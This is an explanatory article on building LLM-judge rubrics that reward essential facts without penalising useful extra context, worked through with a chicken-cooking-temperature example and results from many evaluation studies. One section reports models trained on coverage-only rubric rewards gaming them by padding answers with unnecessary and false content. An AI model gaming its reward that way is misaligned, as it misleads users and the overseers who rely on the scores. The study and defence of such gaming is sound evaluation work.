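If an optional fact is mislabelled as vital, a concise answer loses marks for leaving it out, and an incomplete answer can get full marks if the essential fact it omits is mislabelled as okay.

Rankings may be less affected than scores. In the 2003 pilot, two assessors each made a list for every question. Three of the eight systems scored about 0.1 higher with one assessor's lists than with the other's, but only two nearly tied systems changed places. Judgements also vary when the list stays the same. In 2004, some teams submitted identical answers twice, and one pair received different scores on 12 of 64 questions. These differences largely cancelled out, and no pair's average scores differed by more than 0.012.

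### Useful facts missing from the list

Under the 2003 rule, a useful fact that nobody listed gets no allowance, so the formula counts it as padding. The strict vital score ignores the fact, which is less harmful but still gives the model no credit.

The pilot's assessors reduced this risk by building their lists from all the systems' answers. A newer model can still include something useful that none of the earlier answers had. A developer should look for useful passages that match no listed fact, especially in low-scoring answers, add the missing facts and score every system again. Otherwise the list will gradually favour models that write like the ones used to make it.

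### Rewarding models for saying everything

The opposite problem occurs when a score counts only the facts an answer covers, because a model can then raise its score by mentioning everything the rubric might include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that most of the weight in the rubrics it analysed goes to content that should be present. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it could become bloated or misleading.

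In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on such a score, rewarding it for covering the items in medical rubrics. Its answers became more complete but also longer, with more unnecessary and false content. When GPT-5.4 compared them with the original model's answers, the trained model's win rate was only 10.6%.

They add a precision score to solve this. An LLM divides the answer into roughly sentence-sized units and matches them to the rubric. Each rubric item is worth one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences on the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the LLM. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and an F score combines it with coverage. With this reward, the win rate rose to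 68.0%, while coverage stayed about the same. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. GPT-5.4 chose the winners, so these figures do not establish how people would rate the answers.

This precision score could bring back the penalty on useful extra context, because "necessary" means useful for meeting an item in the rubric. Suppose the chicken rubric lists only the temperature. An answer that gives the temperature in one sentence and the probe advice in another has a precision of 0.5. With equal weight on precision and coverage, that answer scores 0.67, while the temperature alone scores 1. Adding the advice to the rubric would fix this but might lower the short answer's coverage. The 2003 rule avoids this trade-off because okay facts count towards precision but not recall.

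### Letting people choose the facts

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that people should decide what matters and that the LLM should only do the matching. If an LLM also chooses the facts, the evaluation becomes circular, because a model can score well by writing what another LLM would write. Dietz argues that asking people to approve an LLM's list is not enough, because they tend to accept what they are shown. The TREC raters, for example, agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its labels.

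In Dietz's prototype, the expert therefore acts first. The expert reads anonymised answers in random order, highlights important passages or writes notes, and marks each fact "must have", "should have" or "avoid". An LLM then rewords the note so that it is easier to match. The expert can see which answers the new fact would match and revise wording that is too broad or too narrow. Disputed scores are easier to investigate because each one can be traced to a fact that a person chose. The paper reports no experiment comparing these lists with ones an LLM wrote, so the argument rests mainly on the evidence of circularity and anchoring.

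In the 2024 TREC results, the automatic scores agreed better with assessors who had edited GPT-4o's draft than with those who started from nothing. These results are consistent with anchoring but do not prove it, because the two groups had different questions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes another track that already divides the work much as Dietz recommends. The track's longer reports were matched automatically against facts that people had curated.

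The main objection is that making the lists of facts takes a long time. NIST's assessors needed about 2.5 hours per question to write facts from scratch and about an hour to edit a draft. At those rates, 200 questions would take about 500 hours from scratch or 200 hours with drafts, though the developer could reuse the lists for every new model.

K-QA suggests a way to keep people in charge that takes less work if good human answers already exist. Physicians had spent about 400 hours writing their answers. GPT-4 then suggested how to divide the answers into statements, and the physicians changed, removed or added about 7% of the statements. That stage took about 30 hours. Discussing which statements were essential took another 20 hours, or about six minutes per question.

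## Fitting the rubric to the type of response

Listing the facts for each question takes hours, and nobody can do it for questions that users have not yet asked. A quicker option is to write one rubric for each response type, such as a short fact, a set of instructions or an explanation. This rubric cannot list the vital and okay facts for a particular question, but it can describe which kinds of content are essential, welcome or padding in that type of answer.

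### How much readers expect

In his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice proposed the maxim of quantity, which says that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. He had doubts about the second half. He noted that saying too much may only waste time, although it can also confuse listeners, who may look for a reason for the extra detail. Under either half, the right amount depends on the request, so a single length limit for every answer cannot express the maxim.

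Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, turned a similar idea into instructions for human raters. More than 6,400 people compared pairs of answers, producing a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. They rated verbosity against the length the prompt led them to expect. For example, "yes" is a succinct reply to a yes-or-no question, but it becomes verbose if followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation. Two answers of the same length can therefore get opposite ratings when the prompts differ.

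Under the guidelines, length affects the choice between two answers only when they are otherwise tied, in which case raters slightly prefer the shorter one. Raters mark down irrelevant or repeated material under clarity, and missing information under completeness. They generally prefer answers with relevant explanations that make them clearer. Ties can't occur when grading a single answer, so a rubric built on these guidelines needs no separate deduction for length.

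The guidelines require an answer with the top helpfulness score to be "to the point without any unnecessary information", but again leave "unnecessary" undefined. Wang and colleagues also excluded requests for medical, legal, financial and insurance advice, where an extra warning may matter most. The raters agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89), but only after the researchers had removed outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs, so the figure is weak evidence that the instructions were clear.

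For some requests a short answer really is enough. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* presents YapBench, a benchmark with 304 such prompts. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help", to which an assistant should reply by asking what the user needs. Another 126 are short factual questions, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear, then measured how far models exceeded it:

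excess length = max(0, characters in the model's answer − characters in the shortest sufficient answer)

This score was kept separate from correctness. The median excess varied about tenfold across 76 models. Some models answered unclear messages with long guesses, and others surrounded a one-line command with headings and explanation.

The researchers rewrote or removed prompts when they kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer. YapBench therefore covers the requests where brevity is least controversial. It cannot measure how common such requests are in real use. Its score also counts useful context as excess, so the probe advice would add 60 characters to the chicken answer's total.

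People with more complicated questions want more in an answer. The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public trials of an assistant that uses published government guidance to answer questions. Users liked clear, concise answers but also valued links and step-by-step lists that helped them decide what to do next. Answers that assessors marked inaccurate often addressed only part of the question. The six evaluation criteria in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) include factual completeness but not conciseness.

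### Rubrics that accept extra content

Some existing rubrics already instruct the judge not to penalise additions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) graded answers with a prompt adapted from the rubric for SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions. An answer is correct if it contains all the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it, so the chicken answer passes. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is what Barack Obama's children are called, and a correct answer can add their birth dates but not a third child.

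In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a more permissive rule because the models they tested were chatty. They told GPT-4o to accept an answer if any part of it agreed with the correct answer, even if it was verbose and reached the point late. They told it to reject an answer only if the answer contradicted the correct one or matched a listed wrong one.

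Two of the researchers graded 235 answers by the same criteria. They agreed with each other on 95.7% (kappa 0.917), and GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% (0.814) and with the other on 86.0% (0.733). So a judge can apply this kind of rule nearly as consistently as people do. To test whether the instruction prevented false rejections, a developer would have to run the same judge without it.

Both prompts have the judge check additions only against the correct answer, so other false statements can pass. In one example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a model correctly says that Yves Saint Laurent was born in Algeria, then adds as a "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. Saint Laurent grew up in Oran and left for Paris as a teenager. The mistake doesn't contradict the birthplace, so the answer would pass. Such a mistake may be tolerable in a trivia quiz, but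 an invented detail about medicine or food could hurt someone. A rubric for those subjects should accept additions only if they are true and give the judge a source to check them against.

#### When a warning is essential

Physicians sometimes require warnings in an answer. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces the criteria for one HealthBench question, in which someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. An answer earns 9 points for describing serious warning signs and 8 for explaining common complications. It loses 10 points if it fails to advise calling for help and preparing for a transfer, and another 10 if it suggests pulling strongly on the baby's head. The person didn't ask for warning signs, but an answer that left them out would be dangerous, and a judge told to reward brevity in general could easily prefer that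 answer.

A scoring formula can have the same effect. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses 22,066 questions and expected answers that an LLM wrote from pages on the UK government's website. Its software first separates answers from refusals. It treats a response with a disclaimer, or with advice to consult an expert, as a normal answer, because the researchers consider disclaimers good practice. It then splits each answer into claims and calculates precision as the share of those claims that the expected answer supports. A sound warning that the expected answer lacks therefore lowers precision, much as it does in Ragas' formula.

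The penalty seems to have been mild. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 16.6 more claims per answer than the expected answers did, and still had the highest average score, 0.87 out of 1. For a score that high, the judge must have counted at least 77% of Haiku's claims as supported. The expected answers average about 500 characters, so the judge, a small Llama model, probably matched several claims to the same fact or accepted claims that the expected answer did not support.

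Majithia and colleagues also report the number of additional claims as a separate measure of verbosity, so a developer can monitor length without mixing it into the quality score. When they put three example answers in the prompt, six of the 11 models made fewer claims, and five of those six got lower factual scores. The drops were small, between 0.006 and 0.045, but they suggest the models cut supported facts along with the filler.

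#### When the right response is not an answer

For questions with no answer or several possible answers, Xie and colleagues used a separate judge prompt that accepts a response if it admits uncertainty, points out a false assumption, asks for clarification or covers several interpretations. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, so a response that asks which one the user means should pass. Under the SimpleQA-style prompt, the same response would count as "not attempted" because it asks for more context.

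The judge agreed with one person on 84 of 100 responses. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge accepted a response as a proper abstention and the person did not. All 100 questions were unanswerable, so the check does not show how the judge would treat a model that refuses a reasonable request.

Refusing too readily is a problem for users. In the first GOV.UK Chat trial, some people got no answer because they had phrased their question ambiguously, so the Government Digital Service let the assistant ask clarifying questions. Where the published guidance is limited, the team would rather give a partial answer and acknowledge the gap, or give no answer, than give a misleading one.

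### Putting the criteria in order

One answer may be complete but wordy and another brief but incomplete, so a rubric also has to specify which fault is worse. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) sets out an order of criteria for comparing two answers based on supplied documents. The judge first considers whether the model was right to answer or refuse. It then prefers the answer that is more faithful to the documents, then the more complete one, and considers conciseness only if the answers are still tied. The researchers put conciseness last because an answer should not leave out relevant content to be brief.

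This order protects essential content but not useful extra context. If two answers are equally faithful and complete, the judge should prefer the one without extraneous information, even if that information is true. The chicken answer fares better under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, which count relevant explanations as a strength before length is considered.

A judge may not follow the order of criteria it is given. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models, now several generations old, on 2,000 pairs of answers. They showed each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a judge as correct only if it chose the better answer both times. Guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest overall, at 55.3%, but on conciseness it scored 15.3% for answers to questions and 27.0% for summaries. The judges did somewhat better on conciseness when the prompt contained only that criterion,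 which is a reason to assess padding in a separate call and then combine the results.

For single-answer grading, a developer can turn the order into limits on the score. An answer that lacks essential content might get no more than 2 out of 5, however concise it is, while padding might lower the score of a correct and complete answer by one or two points at most.

### Seven response types

The table applies these ideas to seven response types. "Evidence" in the last column means that researchers compared the judgments of a judge using a similar rule with human judgments. "Partial evidence" means that experts wrote and used such criteria, but the agreement figures do not separate out this type of response. The other rows are recommendations.

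| Response type | Essential | Neutral or rewarded | Penalised | Rubric wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fact | The correct fact, clearly stated | Neutral: brief, true and relevant context | False claims; padding that hides the fact | "Accept the correct fact. Do not deduct for true, relevant additions." | Evidence: Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Instructions | Every necessary step, in a workable order | Rewarded: tips that prevent a likely mistake | Missing steps; long background before the first step | "Could the user finish the task with this answer alone?" | Recommendation, in line with what GOV.UK Chat users valued |
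| Explanation | The main reasons, at the level the user needs | Rewarded: examples, definitions and limits that aid understanding | Repetition; digressions | "Ask whether each addition helps the reader understand, not whether the user requested it." | Recommendation, adapted from Wang and colleagues |
| Advice where a missing warning could cause harm | The main advice, danger signs and when to get help | Rewarded: details that affect what is safe for this person | Unsafe advice; a missing warning; a vague disclaimer in place of a specific one | "Treat the listed warnings as required, even if the user did not ask for them." | Partial evidence: physicians' criteria in Dhole |
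| Summary or fixed format | The source's main points, in the requested form | Neutral: only the context a reader needs to follow it | Claims that the source does not support; minor details; excess length | "Deduct for unsupported content and for breaking the requested format or length." | Recommendation |
| Refusal or clarifying question | The reason the model cannot answer, or the detail it needs | Rewarded: an answer for each likely meaning; a safe next step | Guesses; refusal of a reasonable request; lectures | "Accept a response that identifies the real problem and tells the user what to do next." | Evidence for unanswerable questions only: Xie and colleagues |
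| Research report | An answer to each part of the question, with sources and main uncertainties | Rewarded: opposing evidence and relevant background | Unsupported claims; repetition; sections unrelated to the question | "Credit findings that the cited sources support. Do not deduct for length alone." | Recommendation |

Even the rows marked "evidence" support the treatment of useful extra context only indirectly. None of these studies added useful context to some answers and checked whether the rule protected it from being penalized, as the added-content test would.

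The types describe what the user needs, which can differ from what the form of the question suggests. A request for a single shell command belongs with short facts, even though a command is technically an instruction. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller looks like a request for a short fact, but a good answer may need a warning about other medicines that contain the same drug.

### Whether specific rubrics work better

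Dhole compared rubrics at four levels of detail on HealthBench questions. Judges from the Qwen family graded a good and a bad answer to each question in one of four ways:

- with no rubric, giving one overall score
- with five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- with criteria from a set of 37 that apply to many questions
- with the criteria that physicians wrote for that particular question

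The judges most consistently scored the good answer higher when they had the question-specific criteria. The 37 shared criteria also worked better than no rubric. The judges often decided that both answers met the coarser criteria, which produced many ties. Almost any answer about labour complications could count as "complete" if the rubric doesn't list what a complete answer contains.

The test probably exaggerates the advantage of specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, and an LLM wrote the bad ones by answering each question while following criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Those answers will naturally fail the right criteria, whereas the weak answers models give in practice usually stay on topic and are harder to tell from good ones.

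Rubrics for response types fall between general rubrics and question-specific ones. Results for the 37 shared criteria, the closest comparison, suggest that type rubrics should help, but less than a list of facts for each question would.

Dhole did not check whether the judges' scores in this comparison matched people's. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark with detailed rubrics, reports that its judge matched three legal experts on an average of 79.4% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589. That agreement is respectable, but a figure for detailed rubrics alone cannot show that a general rubric would have done worse. To test that, a developer would have to grade the same answers with both kinds of rubric and compare each set of scores with the same human labels.

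### What separate rubrics cost

#### Requests in the wrong category

A developer could use an LLM classifier to decide which rubric applies. According to the Government Digital Service, GOV.UK Chat already uses an LLM to identify whether a message is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer, and then to pick a suitable way to respond.

Choosing rubrics by simple rules is riskier. To balance their training data, Ibrahim and colleagues sorted conversations by matching words, and checked for factual questions before advice. Any message that began with "What" or "How" counted as factual. That was good enough for drawing a varied sample, but if a developer chose rubrics the same way, "What should I do about chest pain?" would get the short-fact rubric, and the judge could pass an answer without a warning.

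Separate rubrics still help when the classifier occasionally picks the wrong one. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers with the right rubric, 70% with the wrong one and 88% with a single general rubric. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of requests, the judge accepts 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70, or 92.5%, of good answers. On this measure, separate rubrics are better than the general one as long as the classifier is wrong about fewer than 28% of requests. But the average doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, so when a request could belong to two types and one of them involves possible harm, the developer should use the rubric that requires the warning.

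The classifier should be given only the request. If it were also given the answer, it might label a long-winded reply to a factual question as an explanation, and the judge would then not penalize the padding. For a fixed test set, people can check the response types once and store them with the questions, so that every model's answer to a given question is scored with the same rubric.

#### More labels and more writing

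Each rubric needs its own check against human scores. With 50 good and 50 bad answers per type, seven types require 700 labelled answers. Even then, if the judge's sensitivity for a type is 90%, the margin of error on that estimate is about 8 percentage points. A developer can start with a general rubric and write separate ones only for the types where the signed error is large, or merge types that need the same rules.

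Asking an LLM to write the rubrics saves time but can introduce errors. Dhole had Qwen3-14B write criteria for HealthBench questions, then used them to grade physicians' answers. The answers averaged 0.366 under the physicians' own criteria and −0.035 under Qwen's.

One likely reason appears in the published example about labour complications. Half of Qwen's ten criteria attach negative points to good behaviour, such as −5 for an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The judge adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets, so an answer that takes this care loses five points. When the prompt included physicians' criteria for 20 similar questions, the average rose to 0.408, close to the correct figure, although the new rubrics were more repetitive. The rank correlation with the scores from physicians' criteria rose from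 0.426 to only 0.545. A person should at least check that each criterion with negative points describes a fault.

#### Scores that no longer share a scale

If two rubrics differ, a 4 for a short factual answer and a 4 for a research report mean different things. The range of scores can differ too. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of multilingual models, describes a judge that received a separate rubric for each task, with the lowest and highest score set in the prompt. Averaging raw scores from a 1-to-5 scale and a 0-to-1 scale would be meaningless, and converting both to percentages would not make the standards equally demanding.

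The overall average also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model passes 90% of short factual questions and 60% of research reports. It scores 84% on a test with 80% short questions and 20% reports, but 75% on a test with equal numbers of each. Developers should report a result for each type. If they also need a single number, they should fix each type's weight in advance and use the same weights for every model and version.

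### The chicken rubric, rewritten

The rubric that gave the chicken answer a 3 offered full marks for matching the reference and deducted points for unrequested information. A rewritten version starts with three notes for the judge:

- **Essential content:** the answer gives 74 °C or 165 °F as the minimum internal temperature. This is a minimum, and a good answer may say more.
- **Optional content:** the cook should put the probe in the thickest part of the meat and keep it off the bone. Do not require this advice or deduct points for it. Treat other additions the same way if they are true and help someone cook chicken safely.
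- **Padding:** repetition, filler, or text that does not help someone cook chicken, such as the history of poultry farming.

The judge then chooses one of five scores:

- **5:** The temperature is correct, and everything else is true and useful.
- **4:** The temperature is correct and easy to find, but the answer contains some padding.
- **3:** The temperature is correct, but padding makes it hard to find.
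- **2:** The answer gives no temperature, or only a vague sign that the meat is done.
- **1:** The temperature is too low, or other advice in the answer could lead someone to eat undercooked chicken.

If more than one score fits, the judge gives the lowest. Six possible answers show how the rubric works:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "74 °C (165 °F)" | 5 |
| "74 °C (165 °F), measured in the thickest part with the probe off the bone." | 5 |
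| The temperature, followed by the same temperature in other words | 4 |
| The temperature in the middle of four paragraphs about poultry farming | 3 |
| "Cook it until the juices run clear." | 2 |
| "74 °C (165 °F), measured just under the skin." | 1 |

The last answer would pass the SimpleQA-style rule because nothing in it contradicts the reference temperature. It fails here because meat near the surface heats first, so a cook who followed the advice could take the chicken out while the middle was still undercooked. If the human graders had scored the answer with the probe advice above the bare temperature, the developer would give a 5 only to answers that include that advice and lower the bare temperature to a 4.

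## Revising the rubric, adjusting the scores and checking again

The rewritten chicken rubric should stop the judge from marking down the probe advice, but the developer can't be sure until the judge has used it on answers that people have scored. Most rubrics need several rounds of revision, and a change that fixes one kind of error can cause another.

### The repair loop

The developer works on the calibration set, leaves the held-out set alone, and repeats the first five of these steps:

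1. Run the judge and list every answer where its score differs from the human label. Group the list by response type, then by whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.
2. Read about 20 answers from the largest group and decide whether the rubric, the human label or the judge is at fault in each.
3. Change one thing that should fix the most common fault.
4. Rescore the whole calibration set, including answers the judge scored correctly before.
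5. Keep the change if it helps that group and does no harm elsewhere. Otherwise, undo it.
6. When further changes stop helping, run the final version once on the held-out set and report that result.

Grouping errors by direction prevents a common mistake. Suppose the judge scores 20 explanations one point too low and 20 refusals one point too high. The overall signed error is zero, and telling the judge to be more generous would fix the explanations but make the refusals worse.

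To find out whether the rubric or the judge is at fault, the developer can ask a person to apply the rubric literally. If that person also gives the chicken answer a 3, the rubric is wrong. If the person gives it a 5, the judge has misapplied a sound rubric, and a worked example, a source to check against or a different model may help more than rewording the rubric.

If a new rater who has seen neither score agrees with the judge's score, the human label may be wrong. But rechecking only the disagreements biases the labels, because every correction moves a label towards the judge's score, while mistakes that the judge and the first rater share stay in the data. The new rater should also regrade a random sample of the agreements to estimate how many shared mistakes remain.

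### How much scores change by chance

Many judges give different verdicts when they grade the same answer twice. A developer can't attribute a change to a new rubric if the change is smaller than this random variation.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured the noise floor for a judge that decides whether answers about medical images are correct. GPT-5 mini graded 200 free-text answers twice with the original rubric, once with a terse version and once with a wordy version.

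| Rubric | Verdicts that differed from the first run | Agreement with the human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | – | 96.5% |
| Original, run again | 5.5% | 93.0% |
| Terse version | 4.0% | 94.0% |
| Wordy version | 6.0% | 93.0% |

Rewording the rubric changed about as many verdicts as rerunning the original. Agreement was 2.5 points lower with the terse version than on the original rubric's first run, but the original did slightly worse on its second run. A developer who compared the terse version only with that first run might have blamed the wording.

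The sample is small, and the only annotator was one of the researchers, who is not a clinician. The result also applies only to rewordings that keep the same standard. When Sharma and colleagues had an LLM expand and rephrase the criteria, agreement fell by about 20 points, far more than chance would explain. A rule that protects useful extra context changes the standard, so its effect on the affected answers should be well above the noise floor.

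A simple count can separate a real improvement from noise. The developer runs the old and new rubrics on the same answers, then counts the verdicts that the new one fixes and the ones it breaks. The difference is unlikely to be chance if

|fixed − broken| > 2 × √(fixed + broken)

If a new rubric fixes 14 verdicts and breaks 4, the difference of 10 exceeds the threshold of about 8.5, so the improvement is probably real. If it fixes 9 and breaks 5, the difference of 4 is well below the threshold of 7.5.

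### Why repeated tuning overfits

Each round of revision fits the rubric more closely to the answers the developer has read. Some changes, such as a rule that true and relevant additions are welcome, also apply to other answers, but some apply only to the ones already read. For example, a line about thermometer probes in a general rubric for short facts would correct only the chicken answer's score.

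Choosing the best of several rubrics has a similar effect. Suppose ten rubrics would each agree with people on 80% of all answers, and the developer tests them on 50. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 89% by luck, then about 80% on new answers. In practice, rubrics share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every version the developer tries.

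This is why the held-out set is for one final check. If the developer reads the disagreements between the judge and the human scores in that set and revises the rubric again, those answers become part of the calibration set, and the next check needs newly labelled answers.

Published judges don't always have this protection. Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) revised the judge's prompt for *BLUEX v2*, a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, over several rounds by studying the judge's disagreements with people. The judge then matched one reviewer on 89.5% of 200 verdicts and another on 87.0%, while the reviewers matched each other on 94.5%. The paper describes no held-out set, and the verdicts cover only 11 exam subquestions, so agreement on new questions could be lower.

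#### A single rubric against more elaborate methods

Software can also revise a judge's prompt, but it can overfit too. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study by the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to grade single answers:

- one call with the experts' rubric
- the same rubric after an LLM had rewritten it in more detail
- a separate yes-or-no call for each item on an expert's list
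- a set of weighted sub-criteria that an LLM derived from the rubric
- a prompt optimised by DSPy, a program that tries many versions and keeps the one with the smallest error

Five models graded four sets of answers that experts had already scored. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a share of the scale. The "separate criteria" column uses weighted sub-criteria for the first two tasks and the list of items for the other two.

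| Task | One rubric | Rewritten rubric | Separate criteria | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Logs of an AI agent ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every task. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy and the weighted sub-criteria overfitted because both were tuned on synthetic answers. GPT-4.1 wrote each of those answers to fit a particular score, and they may not have resembled real answers.

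Overfitting may not fully explain DSPy's errors. On the DNA task, four of the five models had exactly the same error with DSPy (0.188), although their errors with the single rubric ranged from 0.038 to 0.060. This would happen if the optimised prompts made all four models give nearly every log the same score, in which case the prompts were more likely faulty than overfitted.

Smaller models sometimes did better with a list. On the biology answers, grading one item at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. So the study isn't evidence against lists of vital and okay facts, which are more like the experts' lists than the LLM's sub-criteria. The study also used older models, mostly from OpenAI. Because the experts had scored the answers with the same rubrics, the study can't show what to do when the rubric is faulty.

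A developer should start with one clear rubric and add complexity only if it improves agreement with human scores on answers not used for tuning.

#### A log of one rubric's revisions

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, the source of the earlier example of a judge mistaking useful detail for padding, includes a log of the whole revision process. In each of five rounds, GPT-OSS-20B rated the verbosity of ten answers from 0 to 4 and explained its ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 then revised the rubric using only those explanations and the judge's accuracy.

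The original rubric asked for a verbosity score but described helpfulness. Claude noticed this and, because most human labels were 2, concluded that 2 meant the right amount of detail for the request. Later, the judge gave a 3 to an answer that people had labelled 2. The answer named a chemical symbol and added facts about silicon. Claude then added a rule that relevant extra facts don't make an answer too verbose.

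In the next round, the judge still gave that answer a 3. Claude then went back to an earlier version without the rule because it had the best accuracy so far, 40%. Claude had already undone another edit when accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of one answer in ten, and decisions based on so few answers are mostly due to chance.

The scores were also poor compared with always answering 2, which appears to match about seven of the ten human labels. A second run, with a specially trained version of the judge, ended with a similar error on the ten answers, but its mean squared error on 75 held-out answers was 0.61, against 0.81 in the first run, so the ten answers were not enough to tell which rubric was better.

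The judge's explanations were unreliable too. In different rounds, the judge described the same numbered answer as a reply about a myth, a failed rewrite and a chemical symbol. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* found that such explanations led to worse rubrics than the judge's scores and the correct labels did, for every judge without the special training.

Claude's theory about the labels was only partly right. The labels came from people rating answers for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset. Its guidelines do define verbosity relative to what the user expects, and a 2 means the answer is neither especially long nor especially short for the request. But a long answer can get a 4 even if its length comes from "rich and insightful detail". Claude's rule that relevant facts don't count as verbose therefore contradicts the instructions the raters followed.

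A verbosity label also measures an answer's length relative to its request, not its quality. A developer who wants to know whether people value extra context should use the raters' helpfulness scores and check the rating instructions for what each label means.

### Softening a rubric without passing bad answers

A softer rubric can improve agreement just by making the judge pass more answers. Suppose people accept 90% of a set of answers, and a revision raises the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 95% but lowers its specificity from 95% to 70%. Agreement rises from 81.5% to 92.5%, but the judge now passes 30% of the bad answers instead of 5%. The developer therefore has to test every softer rubric on bad answers as well as on the good answers that the old rubric wrongly failed.

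*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, did this with 21 judges. Each judge looks for one fault, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a shallow explanation, and analysts review the responses it fails. The judges had failed about 140,000 responses in six months, and a second LLM did not confirm 94% of those failures.

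The company made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** Most judges now grade a response up to five times and fail it only if every run fails it. Grading stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost down.
- **A model for each judge.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many judgments about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the response, and a single item on a checklist no longer causes a failure by itself.

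The old rubric for excessive praise, for example, failed a response with three praising phrases close together, so it failed warm feedback that also corrected the student's work. Under the new version, a response fails only if it has at least five such phrases, the judge can quote the praise, the problem is obvious on a careful reading, and the praise crowds out the teaching. If the judge has to search sentence by sentence to reach five, the response passes.

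On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the total number of failures the judges reported fell from 4,002 to 88. The share that were real faults rose from 0.6% (24) to 49% (43). To check that the judges could still recognise bad responses, the team wrote 570 severe failures. The new judges caught all of them, while eight of the old ones had missed some. The team rejected one softer safety rubric because it passed a response that ignored a student's obvious distress and answered only the schoolwork question.

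These results are less certain than they look. The team tuned and tested the judges on the same 2,482 cases, with no held-out set. It checked the old failures partly with fixed rules but reviewed all the new ones by hand. The severe failures were synthetic and deliberately obvious, so catching all of them is weak evidence of how the judges handle borderline cases. Some judges had only 12 severe cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 74%.

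The team also applied the changes together, so it can't say exactly how much each contributed. For three judges, counting a case as a failure only after three failed runs instead of one reduced failures by about 40%. Rohlfs and colleagues believe the new rubrics helped most, and the reading-level judge went from failing 11.3% of cases to none without repeated runs.

Repeated runs remove random errors but not a consistent penalty on useful extra context. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer in 20% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will fail the answer in all five runs only 0.03% of the time. But if the rubric penalises unrequested information, the judge will fail the chicken answer all five times. Requiring all five runs to fail an answer can also hide real faults, since a judge that catches a bad answer in 90% of runs will fail it in all five only 59% of the time.

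The new praise rubric is a better model for the chicken problem. A pass-or-fail rubric could fail an answer for padding only if the judge can quote the padding, a careful reader would agree that it adds nothing, and it makes the answer harder to use. This would keep the judge from failing an answer for its probe advice. The bad answers used to test the rubric should include one that gives a wrong temperature with good probe advice, and one that buries the right temperature in paragraphs about poultry farming.

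### Learning to adjust individual scores

If rewriting the rubric doesn't remove an error, the developer can map the judge's scores onto the human scale, as described earlier. Three methods use more than the judge's overall score to do this.

**LLM-Rubric**, by Hashemi and colleagues, gives its neural network the probability that the judge assigns to every possible response to each rubric question. For conciseness, a judge might put 60% on a 3 and 30% on a 4. The network has some weights shared by all human raters and others specific to each rater, because one rater may give a 3 where another would give a 4.

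The network was trained on 741 ratings of 250 simulated conversations. It was then used to predict how people would rate their satisfaction with their own conversations with an assistant, on a scale from 1 to 4. The root-mean-square error was below 0.5, about half that of the unadjusted judge. A network that used only the question about overall satisfaction also improved on the unadjusted judge, but its predictions were still poor.

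*SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gets ratings on several criteria from one call to the judge, then uses a small number of human labels to fit a mapping from those ratings to human scores. On a set of news summaries, the correlation with human scores was 0.74 with several criteria and 0.60 with one. In another test, plain ratings worked almost as well as full probabilities (0.36 against 0.37), which is useful because many commercial models don't provide their probabilities.

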